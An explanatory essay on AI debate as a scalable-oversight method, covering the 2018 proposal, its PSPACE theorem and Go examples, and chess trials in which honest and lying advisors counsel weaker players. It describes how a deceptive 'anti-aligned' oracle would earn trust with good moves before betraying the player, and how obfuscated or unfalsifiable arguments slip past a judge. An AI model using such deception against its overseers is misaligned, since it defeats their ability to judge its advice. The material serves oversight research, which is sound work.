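# Whether AI debate helps judges assess claims about opponents' hidden responses

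## What debate asks a judge to decide about an opponent's response

AI debate is a method for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors and produce work too difficult to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. If a system is rewarded for winning debates, and honest debaters tend to win, then training should push the system towards honest answers.

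A debate can be about a fact, such as what happened in a story, or about a proposed action. Whether an action is good often depends on how an opponent replies. For example, the value of a chess move depends on the opponent's next move, and the value of a buyer's offer depends on whether the seller accepts it or walks away. The judge may have to rule on the action before anyone has seen the reply. An opponent's reply is a *hidden response* if the judge cannot observe it when ruling on the action.

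### The protocol and its comparisons

In the simplest version, which Irving and colleagues set out, a debate runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

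"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They follow a single line of objection and reply until one of them has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. This keeps the debate short, because they don't list everything that matters about the two places. A debater needs only one flaw to beat an argument, and the judge needs to follow only the dispute about that flaw.

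Later versions vary the roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one debater solves a mathematics problem and the other argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model votes eight times on the result. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change how either side should play. Some researchers also use the word "debate" for a different method, in which several AI models discuss a problem and then take a majority vote, with no judge to persuade.

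The judge can be weaker than the debaters in two ways. In some experiments, the judge has less information because only the debaters have read a story. In others, everyone sees the same problem, but the judge is worse at solving it. Both matter for hidden responses, since a judge may miss a reply because the opponent has concealed it or because the judge isn't good enough to think of it.

To test whether debate helps, researchers can compare it with the judge working alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, give the judge the question and the possible answers with no help from a stronger system. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead ask each judge for an opinion before and after the debate, so that a judge who already knew the answer doesn't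 count as a success for debate.

The other comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single AI system, which may be wrong or lying, argues one side to the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with human experts as consultants. The experimenter assigns the consultant the correct answer half the time and the incorrect answer otherwise. The judge asks questions and then decides. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's word allowance so the judge would read as much argument per round as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, where a person rates one system's output and may reward it for sounding right.

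Consultancy is arguably too easy to beat, because a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time will often mislead a trusting judge. Debate may look good only by comparison. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore use *open consultancy*, in which the system defends an answer it produced itself. The comparison with the judge alone also matters, because debate could beat every form of consultancy and still leave the judge no better off than with no advice.

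### The central claim

The case for debate rests on the 2018 proposal's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent under every objection, so the honest debater needs to find only one inconsistency. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes how this should work on a large problem. The debater picks out a flawed part of the opponent's argument, then a flawed part of the defence of that part, and so on until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a human to judge.

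Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Irving and Amodei repeat this caution in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, and add that training is not guaranteed to lead the debaters to correct statements. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says debate could fail because the judge cannot tell the truth from a sophisticated lie, or because the debate grows too long for a person to follow. The honest debater may also face an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing a flaw that neither debater can locate, so the judge cannot tell it from a sound one.

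Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formulate the claim mathematically. In their model, both debaters know the true state of the world. The judge does not, but can run one check on it after hearing the arguments. A debate promotes the truth if it always ends with the correct answer when both debaters play optimally. They expect debate to work for a system of equations, where anyone can see who won. They are less sure about "which restaurant should I visit today?", where a compelling lie may defeat the right answer. For such questions, they also suggest relaxing the assumption that the debaters know everything, since a debater may know only some of what the diner likes.

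That assumption may not hold when debaters argue about an opponent's next move. Both may be guessing, whereas debaters who have read the same story both know how it ends.

### Claims that a quotation or a calculation settles

A judge can settle some disputes with evidence that neither debater can alter. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, debaters can quote short passages from the story, and the software highlights these so that the judge knows they are exact. If Alice says that a character left the ship and Bob denies it, one of them can quote the relevant sentence. The judge then knows that the sentence is in the story, though its meaning may still be in dispute.

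Debate can also settle a calculation far too large for the judge to do. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. Irving and colleagues have her also state how many there are below half a million, which fixes a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks a part, and after about twenty splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract the counts and test whether that one number is prime. If Bob knows the right counts, Alice cannot win with a false total.

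### Why a response may be hidden

Claims about an opponent's reply can lack such a resting place, and there are three different reasons why.

**An opponent's response may be hidden because nobody has found it.** Suppose a landlord writes a lease meant to stop tenants from leaving early without paying a penalty. The landlord and tenant can both read the whole lease, but clauses 4 and 19 together may give the tenant a way out that neither has noticed, though a search could find it. Board games are the purest example. As *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (2022) notes, Go has explicit rules, and both players see every piece and every move, yet everyone at the board can still miss a strong reply. A judge can often check a reply once someone has pointed it out, just as the landlord can read the two clauses. In Go, the debaters can also settle the matter by *playing out* the position,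 making both sides' moves until the result is clear.

An opponent may conceal their response. When a couple bid for a house by sealed envelope, whether they win depends on a rival's bid, which they can't learn by studying the rules of the sale. Game theorists distinguish *imperfect information*, where a player cannot see some earlier move or card, from *incomplete information*, where a player does not know what the others want or what an outcome is worth to them. The couple face both, because they can't see the rival's bid and don't know how badly the rival wants the house. More argument would not supply this information. Irving and colleagues give the limiting case of a coin that nobody ever reveals, where two debaters cannot usefully debate whether it shows heads or tails.

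**The answer depends on what this opponent will do.** An employee wonders whether to ask her manager for a ten per cent raise. Even if the budget is public and she can list every possible answer (yes, no, a smaller raise, ask again in spring), she doesn't know which one the manager will give. The manager may not know either until she asks. Researchers who build game-playing programs call this problem *opponent modelling*, which *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020) defines as modelling what other agents will do in response to events, including one's own actions.

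Real disputes mix these reasons. The manager may have a concealed budget as well as a temper, and the employee may have overlooked an answer that leaves her worse off than before. Separating the reasons is still useful because they need different remedies. An undiscovered reply requires a search. A concealed one requires disclosure that the judge can trust, or a plan that works whatever the opponent is hiding. An uncertain decision requires evidence about the person who will make it.

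### Two meanings of "this plan is good"

A claim about a plan can concern everything the opponent could do, or it can concern what the opponent will do. A *worst-case claim* is a claim that no available response defeats the action, or that none costs more than a stated amount. A *behavioural prediction* is a claim about what a particular opponent will in fact do. In symbols, let *u*(*a*, *r*) be the planner's payoff when the planner takes action *a* and the opponent replies with *r*. The worst-case claim is that

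*u*(*a*, *r*) ≥ *v* for every available response *r*,

where *v* is the least that the planner will settle for. A behavioural prediction instead gives each response a probability *p*(*r*), and the plan is good in this second sense if the average payoff, Σ *p*(*r*) *u*(*a*, *r*), is at least *v*.

A worst-case claim about a plan can be false when a behavioural prediction about the same plan is true. A cyclist stops at a library for ten minutes. She can carry her £300 bicycle inside, which is, say, £5 worth of trouble, or leave it outside on a thin cable. A thief with bolt cutters could cut the cable in seconds, so in the worst case she loses £300 by leaving the bicycle outside, and carrying it in is the better plan. But if the chance of such a thief coming in those ten minutes is one in a thousand, she loses 30 pence on average, and the cable stays the better plan until the chance reaches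 one in sixty. "The cable is good enough" is therefore false as a worst-case claim and very likely true as a behavioural prediction, and a judge who hears only those words doesn't know which of the two to rule on.

Bob can refute a worst-case claim by naming one response that works. Debate was designed for this kind of dispute. In a two-step debate, as Irving and colleagues formalise it, Alice wins if she can find a statement *x* such that every reply *y* by Bob still leaves the judge on her side. If *x* is a plan and *y* is the opponent's response, that is a worst-case claim, and the judge has to examine only the one response that Bob chose. Naming a response that works does little to refute a behavioural prediction. If Bob points out that bolt cutters would open the lock, Alice can agree and add that nobody outside the library is carrying any. The judge then needs to know about thieves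 rather than locks.

If no available response defeats a plan, no opponent will defeat it, whatever their habits. But correctly predicting that a careless opponent will miss the winning reply does not show that the plan is safe against a careful one.

Both kinds of claim are common wherever people plan against adversaries. A chess program that uses minimax, the standard method of choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad, assumes the opponent has the same knowledge as the program. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that this assumption is appropriate for perfect play but may not be when both sides rely on rough estimates. Security planners have long made a similar assumption, that an attacker will pick the optimal response. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) objects that real thieves, poachers and hackers have partial knowledge and human biases,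 so a defender who accounts for these may do better. However, *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) warns that a plan tuned to a predicted opponent can do very badly if the prediction is wrong, and that an opponent may even display a habit early on to mislead the planner.

Some planners therefore combine a prediction of the opponent's behaviour with protection against the worst case. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes one way to do this in two-player zero-sum games. The planner assumes that the opponent follows the predicted habits with probability *p* and otherwise plays a *best response*, the reply that gives the opponent the highest payoff against a fixed strategy. The resulting plan does well if the prediction is right and limits the damage if it is wrong. A debate about such a plan would contain both a behavioural prediction and a worst-case claim, and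 evidence for the prediction would not establish the worst-case claim.

### What is at stake in the judge's ruling

This leaves open whether debate still helps a judge when the deciding fact is someone else's reply. The answer may well differ between a lease, a sealed bid and a request for a raise. To count as helping, debate must lead the judge to do better than they would alone, and preferably better than they would with a consultant.

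Defeating a worst-case claim requires a *counter-strategy*, a way of responding that defeats or exploits the proposed action. Looking through possible responses for one is *counter-strategy search*. Debate appears to assign this search to the right party, because Bob wins if he finds the tenant's loophole and so has an incentive to read the lease as she would. If he also chooses the tenant's moves, he is *role-playing the opponent*, which means that one debater chooses the moves or decisions of the adversary the claim is about. Bob may still miss a loophole that everyone else has missed. If the claim is about one particular tenant, his cleverness may also make him a worse stand-in for her.

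Bob may also search for a response that works and not find one. The judge then has Alice's claim that none exists and Bob's failure to find one, which is weak evidence if there are millions of possible responses. Obfuscated arguments seem most likely to arise in cases like this, but whether they do, and for which of these claims, depends on what the debaters can find and what the judge can check.

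## A game of Go played out between two debaters

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid, and the player with the higher score at the end wins. AlphaZero, a program built by DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Irving and colleagues imagine asking it for the best move in some position. AlphaZero names a move for Black, but a novice cannot tell whether the move is good.

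To judge Black's move, the novice would have to find White's best reply, and studying the move harder won't help with that. Kovařík and Carey point out that some moves by AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, looked strange or wrong to experts, so its designers couldn't have trained it by rewarding moves people approved of.

Irving and colleagues therefore ask a second copy of AlphaZero to reply for White. The first copy answers for Black, and they alternate moves until the game ends. The novice then counts the score, without having to evaluate any move or have one explained. The second copy plays the role of the opponent and wins the debate if White wins the game.

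AlphaZero's training also relied on how easy it is to check who has won a finished game. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) observe in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this let the program learn from its own games, even though no human player could have told it what to play next.

### One debater for each quantifier

"Black wins with this move" is a worst-case claim, and a long one when written out in full. There is a move for Black such that, for every reply by White, there is a further move for Black such that, for every reply to that, and so on to the end of the game, Black finishes ahead. Logicians write ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", and call these symbols *quantifiers*. If *x* stands for Black's moves and *y* for White's, the claim is

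∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ … *H*(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …) = 1,

where *H* is the novice's check at the end. It equals 1 if the moves were legal and Black has the higher score, and 0 otherwise.

Any statement of this form can become a game if each quantifier is assigned to a player, who chooses a value for it. AIhub's *practical complexity of optimal play in games for two* (2022) uses the statement that for each whole number there is a larger one as a simple example. Alice picks a number and Bob tries to name a larger one. Bob can always win by adding one to Alice's number, and this strategy proves the statement.

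In the Go debate, Alice plays Black and chooses the move at each "there is" in the claim, while Bob plays White and chooses the move at each "for every". Bob needs only White's most damaging reply, because if Black survives that, Black survives all the others.

If Alice's claim is false, the quantifiers swap, so for every move by Black, White has a reply, and so on, after which Black fails to finish ahead. So exactly one debater has a *winning strategy*, a way of playing that wins whatever the other side does, and it is always the debater whose side is true. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of a debate that works, requiring that the honest debater be able to force the correct verdict against any dishonest strategy.

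### A position with four endings

Suppose a game is nearly over. Black has two moves worth considering, A and B, White has two replies to each, and then the players count. The four possible results are:

| | White replies on the left | White replies on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Black plays A** | Black wins by 6 | Black loses by 3 |
| **Black plays B** | Black wins by 2 | Black wins by 4 |

White will choose whichever reply is worse for Black, so move A is worth −3 to Black and move B is worth 2. Black should therefore play B. The value of the position is max(min(6, −3), min(2, 4)) = max(−3, 2) = 2.

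Now suppose Alice claims that Black can win. She plays B, Bob replies on the left, and the novice counts a two-point win for Black. The novice has seen only one of the four possible endings, and it doesn't show whether Black would have lost if Bob had replied on the right. The novice can rule out that loss only because Bob wanted Black to lose and could have played on the right but didn't. This inference assumes that Bob plays optimally.

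Suppose instead that Alice claims A is a winning move. The claim is false, because Bob can refute it by replying on the right. But if Bob overlooks that reply and plays on the left, Black wins by six. The novice then rules that A wins, and the result looks more convincing than the two-point win that the correct move would have produced. Alice may not have lied, because if she and Bob are copies of one program, she may have overlooked the same reply when she proposed A. Even superhuman programs can miss a winning reply.

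Alice can also lose a debate that she should win. If she claims that Black can win and then plays A, Bob punishes the mistake and the novice wrongly concludes that Black cannot win. If she plays B and Bob replies on the right, his mistake loses White two points but doesn't change the verdict, because Black was already winning. The verdict on who wins can be wrong only if the debater defending the truth makes a mistake, because the other debater has no winning strategy.

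A full game has a couple of hundred moves, which makes a single result harder to interpret. Irving and colleagues remark that an amateur can easily decide who won a game of Go but will struggle to say which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game available. If Alice proposes an excellent move for Black and Black goes on to lose, the cause may be a mistake she made eighty moves later. So they treat one game between strong players as *evidence* about which move was best. Replaying the position would strengthen that evidence if the mistakes were random, but would help little if both copies overlooked the same reply every time.

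### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues extend the argument from Go to any problem with the same structure. They replace the novice with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. They give the debaters unlimited computing power. They then ask how hard a problem this judge can decide with the debaters' help.

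A judge working alone can decide problems that are easy to solve, a class called P. If one system proposes a solution, the judge can also decide problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudoku. This class is called NP, and its formula has one quantifier, ∃*x*. If a second system can reply, the formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y*, as in the position with four endings. Each further turn adds a quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide problems in a class called PSPACE.

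PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computer takes. It includes problems that need vast amounts of time, because a computer can erase and reuse a small memory throughout a long calculation (University of Washington lecture slides).

According to Theorem 1 in the 2018 proposal, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the correct answer. The proof uses the standard result that every problem in PSPACE can be written as ∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*, with a polynomial number of quantifiers and a fast check *H* at the end. In the debate, Alice chooses the ∃ variables, Bob chooses the ∀ variables, and *H* is the judge, so the debater on the true side has a winning strategy.

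The textbook result itself rests on repeated halving, as in the count of primes:

1. Suppose everything in the computer's memory fits into *s* bits. The memory can then be in at most 2^*s* different states. A calculation that runs for longer must repeat a state, after which it loops forever, so any answer arrives within 2^*s* steps.
2. Alice claims that the calculation gets from its starting state to the answer "yes" within that many steps. She states what the memory contains halfway through.
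3. If the claim is false, Bob picks a half that is wrong, Alice gives the midpoint of that half, and so on. After *s* rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

Each round adds "there is a midpoint such that, for both halves, …" to the formula. Without "for both halves", the formula would have to describe each half separately and would double in size every round, according to lecture slides from UMass Amherst. In a debate, Bob avoids the doubling by choosing one half. With 100 bits of memory, 100 rounds are enough to check a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps.

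The result also holds in reverse, because a computer with limited memory can work out who should win any debate of this kind by trying every line in turn and reusing the same memory for each. The same reasoning applies to board games, according to slides from the University of Washington. Deciding who should win is in PSPACE if both players can see everything, positions are short to describe, a win is easy to recognise and the game lasts a polynomial number of moves. Irving and colleagues accordingly list "turn limited Go" among their examples.

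The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. In the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes out the judge's own calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a judge would need to read around 20 bits for a problem whose input is a million bits long. Similarly, a Go novice could check legality by looking only at a move that one debater calls illegal.

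Irving and colleagues warn that "these complexity class arguments are analogies only" and that they don't expect any practical learning system to solve all of PSPACE. Their theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters who can do impossible amounts of work. In the 100-bit example, an honest Alice must know what the memory contains after 2⁹⁹ steps. They conclude, more modestly, that the judge's limits need not be what holds debate back if people can train good enough debaters.

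Later theorists have tried to remove the honest debater's impossible workload. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocols let the honest debater win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) limits both debaters' computing power and aims for correct answers to almost all questions rather than every one. But the 2023 protocols require debaters to write out reasoning that a person could, with enough patience, check step by step, and AlphaZero can only support a move by playing out the game that follows.

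### What other disputes lack

Playing out settles a claim about a Go move under five conditions:

1. The debaters and the judge can see every move.
2. The game ends, and soon enough for the debaters to finish it.
3. The judge can read the result.
4. The debaters are equally strong.
5. The real opponent wants exactly the outcome that earns the role-playing debater its reward.

Go players can see each other's moves, so a reply that Bob finds really is available to White. The couple bidding for a house can't see their rival's sealed bid, so Bob would be making up any figure he named for it. Any plan against an opponent who conceals a choice, such as an intruder whom a guard can't see, raises the same difficulty. Randomness is also a problem. Irving and colleagues note that the halving method fails for a process with random steps, because a dishonest Alice could choose the randomness herself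 and make every step look plausible while reaching an extremely improbable result.

Professional games of Go rarely go beyond 400 moves, though mathematicians have constructed artificial ones of more than 10⁴⁷. For questions that might take too long to settle, Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that they will. Alice claims that 100 moves won't settle the game and then plays to delay, while Bob tries to finish it within 100. If he succeeds, he has shown that she was wrong. Stopping a debate partway is riskier because, as Kovařík and Carey point out, a debater who knows the other side can't reply can get away with bolder claims. They suggest checking whether the result changes when the debaters swap their speaking order. Many real disputes have no natural last move. For example, an employee who is refused a raise can ask again later or look for another job.

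Even in Go, reading the result can take some work, because the players must first agree which stones are "dead", meaning that the opponent could capture them if play continued. The American Go Association's rules, quoted in a forum post titled *End of game under AGA rules vs .sgf files*, allow a player to resume play at this stage, so more moves can settle a disagreement about the score. The landlord and tenant have no equivalent way to settle theirs. If Bob claims that clauses 4 and 19 let the tenant leave, the result depends on how a court would read them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas, so a judge who is new to contracts could easily misread the final position.

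The debaters need to be equally strong, because if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he can't refute. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest using the same model for both, which can match the debaters evenly even if the people in the dispute are badly matched. A tenant who has never read a lease could then have a debater searching for her loophole that is as capable as the one defending the lease for her landlord. But equal strength doesn't guarantee competence. Two equally poor Go players could both miss White's reply on the right and give the novice the wrong verdict about move A.

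**The same aims.** This condition is easy to overlook in Go, where White and Bob both want Black to lose. The judge still has to set the reward carefully. A player who cares only about winning will start risky fights when behind, although these worsen the expected score. If Alice claims that Black wins by at least five points, Bob should win the debate whenever the margin is smaller than five. Otherwise he may lose points by gambling on outright victory, which would make Alice's claim look better than it is.

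The manager's aims are much further from Bob's. If Bob wins the debate when the employee's request fails, he will play a manager who refuses every time. Those refusals refute a claim that the request works even in the worst case, but they are poor evidence of what the manager will do, because a real manager may prefer paying ten per cent more to finding a replacement.

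## Chess players advised by honest and lying advisors

In the Go debate, Bob plays White's reply on the board and Alice must answer it. Debaters more often argue in words. One says how the opponent would reply, the other says why that reply fails, and the judge decides whom to believe without seeing the moves played. In late 2023, members of LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI risk, tried this with chess. Weaker players chose moves on the advice of stronger ones, some of whom were lying.

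As in Go, a strong reply is hidden only until somebody finds it. Anyone can check the advice afterwards with a chess engine, a program that analyses positions. The best engines play far better than any human.

### Oracles that may want the player to lose

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) had proposed a similar test with AI advisors. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only exchange messages with people. A chess player would receive advice from one oracle, chosen at random. A friendly oracle tries to help the player win, and an "anti-aligned" one tries to make the player lose. Both play far better than the player, who knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one is advising them.

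A lying oracle that suggests obviously bad moves gives itself away, so Miller and colleagues expect it to suggest moves that look good until the opponent exploits them a few moves later. The lie works only if the player doesn't foresee the opponent's reply. The best move can look strange to a weaker player, so a friendly oracle may have to suggest a worse one that the player will trust.

Early advice can sometimes show a player whom to trust, as Miller and colleagues illustrate with a game about doors. The player opens two doors in turn, and an oracle that may be friendly or lying recommends a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle recommends the great prize first. A lying oracle won't, because it would lose more by giving away the great prize than it could gain by hiding the small one. A player who finds the great prize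 by following the first recommendation can therefore trust the second.

Now suppose that one door hides a trap that springs only if the player opens that door second, and that the trap's harm far outweighs the great prize's benefit. A lying oracle will give away the great prize to earn trust for its second recommendation, so good early advice doesn't show that an oracle is honest. Chess is closer to this version, since one blunder can lose a game after thirty good moves.

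Miller and colleagues also suggest letting the two oracles debate in front of the player, which they note resembles the 2018 debate proposal. The LessWrong trials grew out of a suggestion by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and used people instead of oracles.

### The first game

Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, reports a game in which a player called Alex had three advisors. Zane advised him honestly, while Adam and Aphyer lied. Alex knew that two of the three were lying but not which two. He played against Komodo 12, a chess program set to a moderate strength.

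The advisors had to reason without computers and couldn't play games against each other for Alex to watch. When Zane first described the plan, a commenter had suggested letting the experts play out the position many times and copying whoever won most, so that liars could win only by making good moves. Zane ruled this out because the experiment was meant to resemble choosing a plan for AI safety, where nobody can carry out the plan, see how it ends and then go back and choose. Another commenter doubted that the ban could work, because advisors are already starting to play when one says that White's queen wins after a capture and another names a bishop move that stops it.

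Zane puts Alex's playing strength at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's rating scale, the advisors' at 1500 to 1600, and Komodo's at perhaps 1200 to 1300. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about one point in eleven games, so Alex would probably have lost on his own. The four people discussed the game in an online chat for about two and a half hours, and Alex sent a screenshot after each move.

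Chess notation gives the move number, the piece and the square it moves to, so "21. Qd5" means White's queen moves to d5 on move 21. Three dots mark a move by Black, an "x" marks a capture, and a move written without a piece letter is a pawn move.

The liars began with good advice. Then one of them, Adam, suggested the pawn push 17. d6. Zane, the honest advisor, had every reason to find a refutation, but considered only two replies by Black and saw that White would do well after either. Komodo played a third reply, 17...b6, which Zane hadn't noticed, and the pawn push turned out to be White's first big mistake.

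Four moves later, Zane and Adam supported 21. Qd5. Aphyer privately thought it was clearly the best move, so he argued against it, warning that Black might trap the queen and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex believed him and played the more passive 21. Qd3. Aphyer had invented the danger, and by his own account he was spreading "random unfalsifiable worries". After the game, an engine showed that Black really could have trapped the queen on d5, so Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

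None of the advisors had found Black's reply. Aphyer warned of a danger but gave no moves that would lead to it, so Alex had nothing to check. Zane could have honestly said that he saw no way to trap the queen, even though there was one. A debater can say "the opponent may have something" about almost any move, and a judge who gives weight to such warnings will sometimes be right by luck.

Komodo soon made several poor moves, and Alex won. Near the end, Zane recommended a pawn push that would have led to a simpler winning position, but the others distrusted it because it gave up material, and Alex played something else. The friendly oracle has the same difficulty getting good advice accepted, though here it did not change the result.

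Before the game ended, Adam admitted that he had been lying, so Alex had to choose between Zane and Aphyer, and he put 70% on Aphyer being the honest advisor. Adam, who knew his own role, had the same two candidates and was 90% sure the honest one was Zane. One guess from each man is weak evidence, but the stronger player may have had an advantage because he could follow the reasons behind the moves.

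Zane found the win encouraging because it suggested that people might be able to tell good advice from that of liars who knew more than they did. But he worried that the gap in skill was too small and that real AI systems would have more than one or two chances to deceive. Aphyer thought the game revealed little about superhuman AI. He had planned to build trust and betray Alex later, but Komodo collapsed before he could. He thought another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough. Miller and colleagues had foreseen that a lying oracle might face this problem, because the strong moves it suggests to win the player's trust may also leave the player with a position that is easy to win without help.

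Alex drew a more hopeful lesson. He concentrated on judging the moves rather than working out who was lying, and he found it much easier to evaluate a suggested move than to come up with a good one. He also treated agreement among all three advisors as a strong signal. This is sound because one of the three must be honest, although an honest advisor can still be mistaken.

Alex's experience supports the part about generating moves, since he recognised good suggestions that he wouldn't otherwise have considered. It is weaker evidence that he could evaluate them. He accepted the bad pawn push on move 17, and he avoided the bad queen move because it seemed risky, without seeing how Black would punish it. Nobody recorded what he would have played alone. Miller and colleagues had suggested having the player choose a move before hearing any advice, then either keep it or switch to one of the oracle's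 suggestions, which would have shown how much the advisors helped. Alex doubted that his success would carry over to a larger gap in skill.

### The second game

Zane's next trial had a larger gap. Max Thibodeaux, who was new to chess, played Black against Komodo 10, which has an official but inflated rating of 1400 on Chess.com. His three advisors had ratings of about 1900 there. Conor Bekaert was honest, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were lying.

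Max struggled with the notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisors suggested. On move 17, Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed Blake and Henri instead. On move 22, Blake told him to capture a rook with his knight, 22...Nxa1. Conor objected strongly that the capture would be a serious mistake. With little time left for discussion, Max took the rook at once. White replied 23. Qxg2, capturing Black's queen, and checkmated Max eleven moves later.

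Zane found the result worrying. With a beginner as the judge, the advisors could hardly discuss how play might go more than a move or two ahead. They had to talk about general strategy instead, and Conor found it harder to justify his advice that way.

However, the reply that decided the game was a single move, "White's queen takes yours", which even a beginner can check on the board given a moment to look. At move 22, the shortage of time probably hurt Max more than the difficulty of the argument did. Zane himself named time as the main cause of Max's problems.

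Max had also misunderstood the rules, thinking that only one advisor was lying. If that had been true, any two advisors who agreed would have included an honest one, and siding with Blake and Henri on move 17 would have been reasonable. With two liars, both advisors who agree could be lying. After the game, Max said he was sure that Blake was lying, and once he learned that there was a second liar, he correctly named Henri with 90% confidence. Max therefore identified both liars but lost, while the player who won had trusted one of them. Identifying liars and choosing good moves are evidently different skills, and a judge may have only one of them.

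Commenters disagreed about how to treat the confusion. One argued that people who rely on expert advice are often rushed and muddled, and that preventing the resulting errors is part of an honest advisor's job. On this view, the experiment should measure those errors. Another replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if every advisor were honest. Zane could have tested this by giving another beginner three honest advisors under the same time limit. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the lies contributed to the loss.

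### Two arguments over one position

In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) tried a simpler format. He chose single chess positions, wrote the arguments of two imaginary AI advisors, and asked LessWrong readers which move they would play. He asked them not to use an engine and, if possible, not to move the pieces.

In the first position, which Willis called the fixed debate, it is Black's turn. The honest advisor, AI A, recommends moving the queen to c5. The deceptive one, AI B, recommends exchanging queens with ...Qxb5. Each criticises the other's move and then answers the criticism made of its own. Five readers gave a view:

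| Reader's rating | Preferred move | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 (US Chess Federation) | ...Qxb5 | Black's pieces looked better placed, and AI A's criticism seemed like nonsense |
| 1900 (Chess.com) | ...Qxb5 | White's pawns looked weak, and Black's position looked solid |
| About 1450 (Chess.com) | ...Qxb5 | AI A's long line was impossible to verify and seemed deceptive |
| About 1400 (Chess.com) | Leaned towards ...Qc5 | AI B had ignored some of White's possible replies |
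| Not stated | ...Qc5 | It looked like a move that Willis had found with a computer |

The better move was ...Qc5. Three of the five readers chose the other move, including the two highest-rated, and one of the two who answered correctly did so by guessing how Willis had made the puzzle.

These answers are weak evidence against debate. Willis admitted that the two moves differed little in strength, and that Black is better off than White after either. The strongest reader dismissed his criticism of ...Qxb5, but Willis really believed it, and he acknowledged that this reader was a better player than he was. That reader was therefore a stronger player than the debaters, while debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the debaters.

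The reader rated about 1450 gives the most useful account. He spent more than 20 minutes on the position and at first sided with AI A. But AI A's line was too long for him to check, and he thought White might have "any number of hidden refutations". He wondered, for instance, why White's queen didn't take an undefended knight. He stopped trusting AI A and chose the weaker move. An engine later showed him that if White takes the knight, Black checkmates in two moves.

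His objection had a short, decisive answer, but the text was fixed and he couldn't ask for it. If he could have made that capture for White and seen what AI A played next, he would have had his answer almost immediately. Instead, he concluded that he can't spot traps in lines three or more moves deep and has to choose whichever advisor is more persuasive.

### The capture that the judge did not ask about

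In Willis's second position, the open debate, it is White's turn, and Black can capture a white pawn on g4. AI C recommends h3, which protects the pawn. AI D recommends h4, which prepares an attack but leaves the pawn unprotected. Readers could question either advisor in the comments, and Willis wrote the answers. The advisors answered only these questions and did not respond to each other.

One reader questioned both advisors at length. He asked AI D whether Black could answer h4 with a knight move or by capturing the h4 pawn with the queen, and AI D confidently explained why each would fail. He also bluffed, telling both advisors that he trusted neither and would play one of two other moves. He ended up about 75% confident in AI D and chose h4.

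AI D was the liar. Engine scores are in units of roughly one pawn, and positive scores favour White. The position scored +2 after h3 and −2 after h4. Both moves in the bluff scored 0, so the player would have done better with either.

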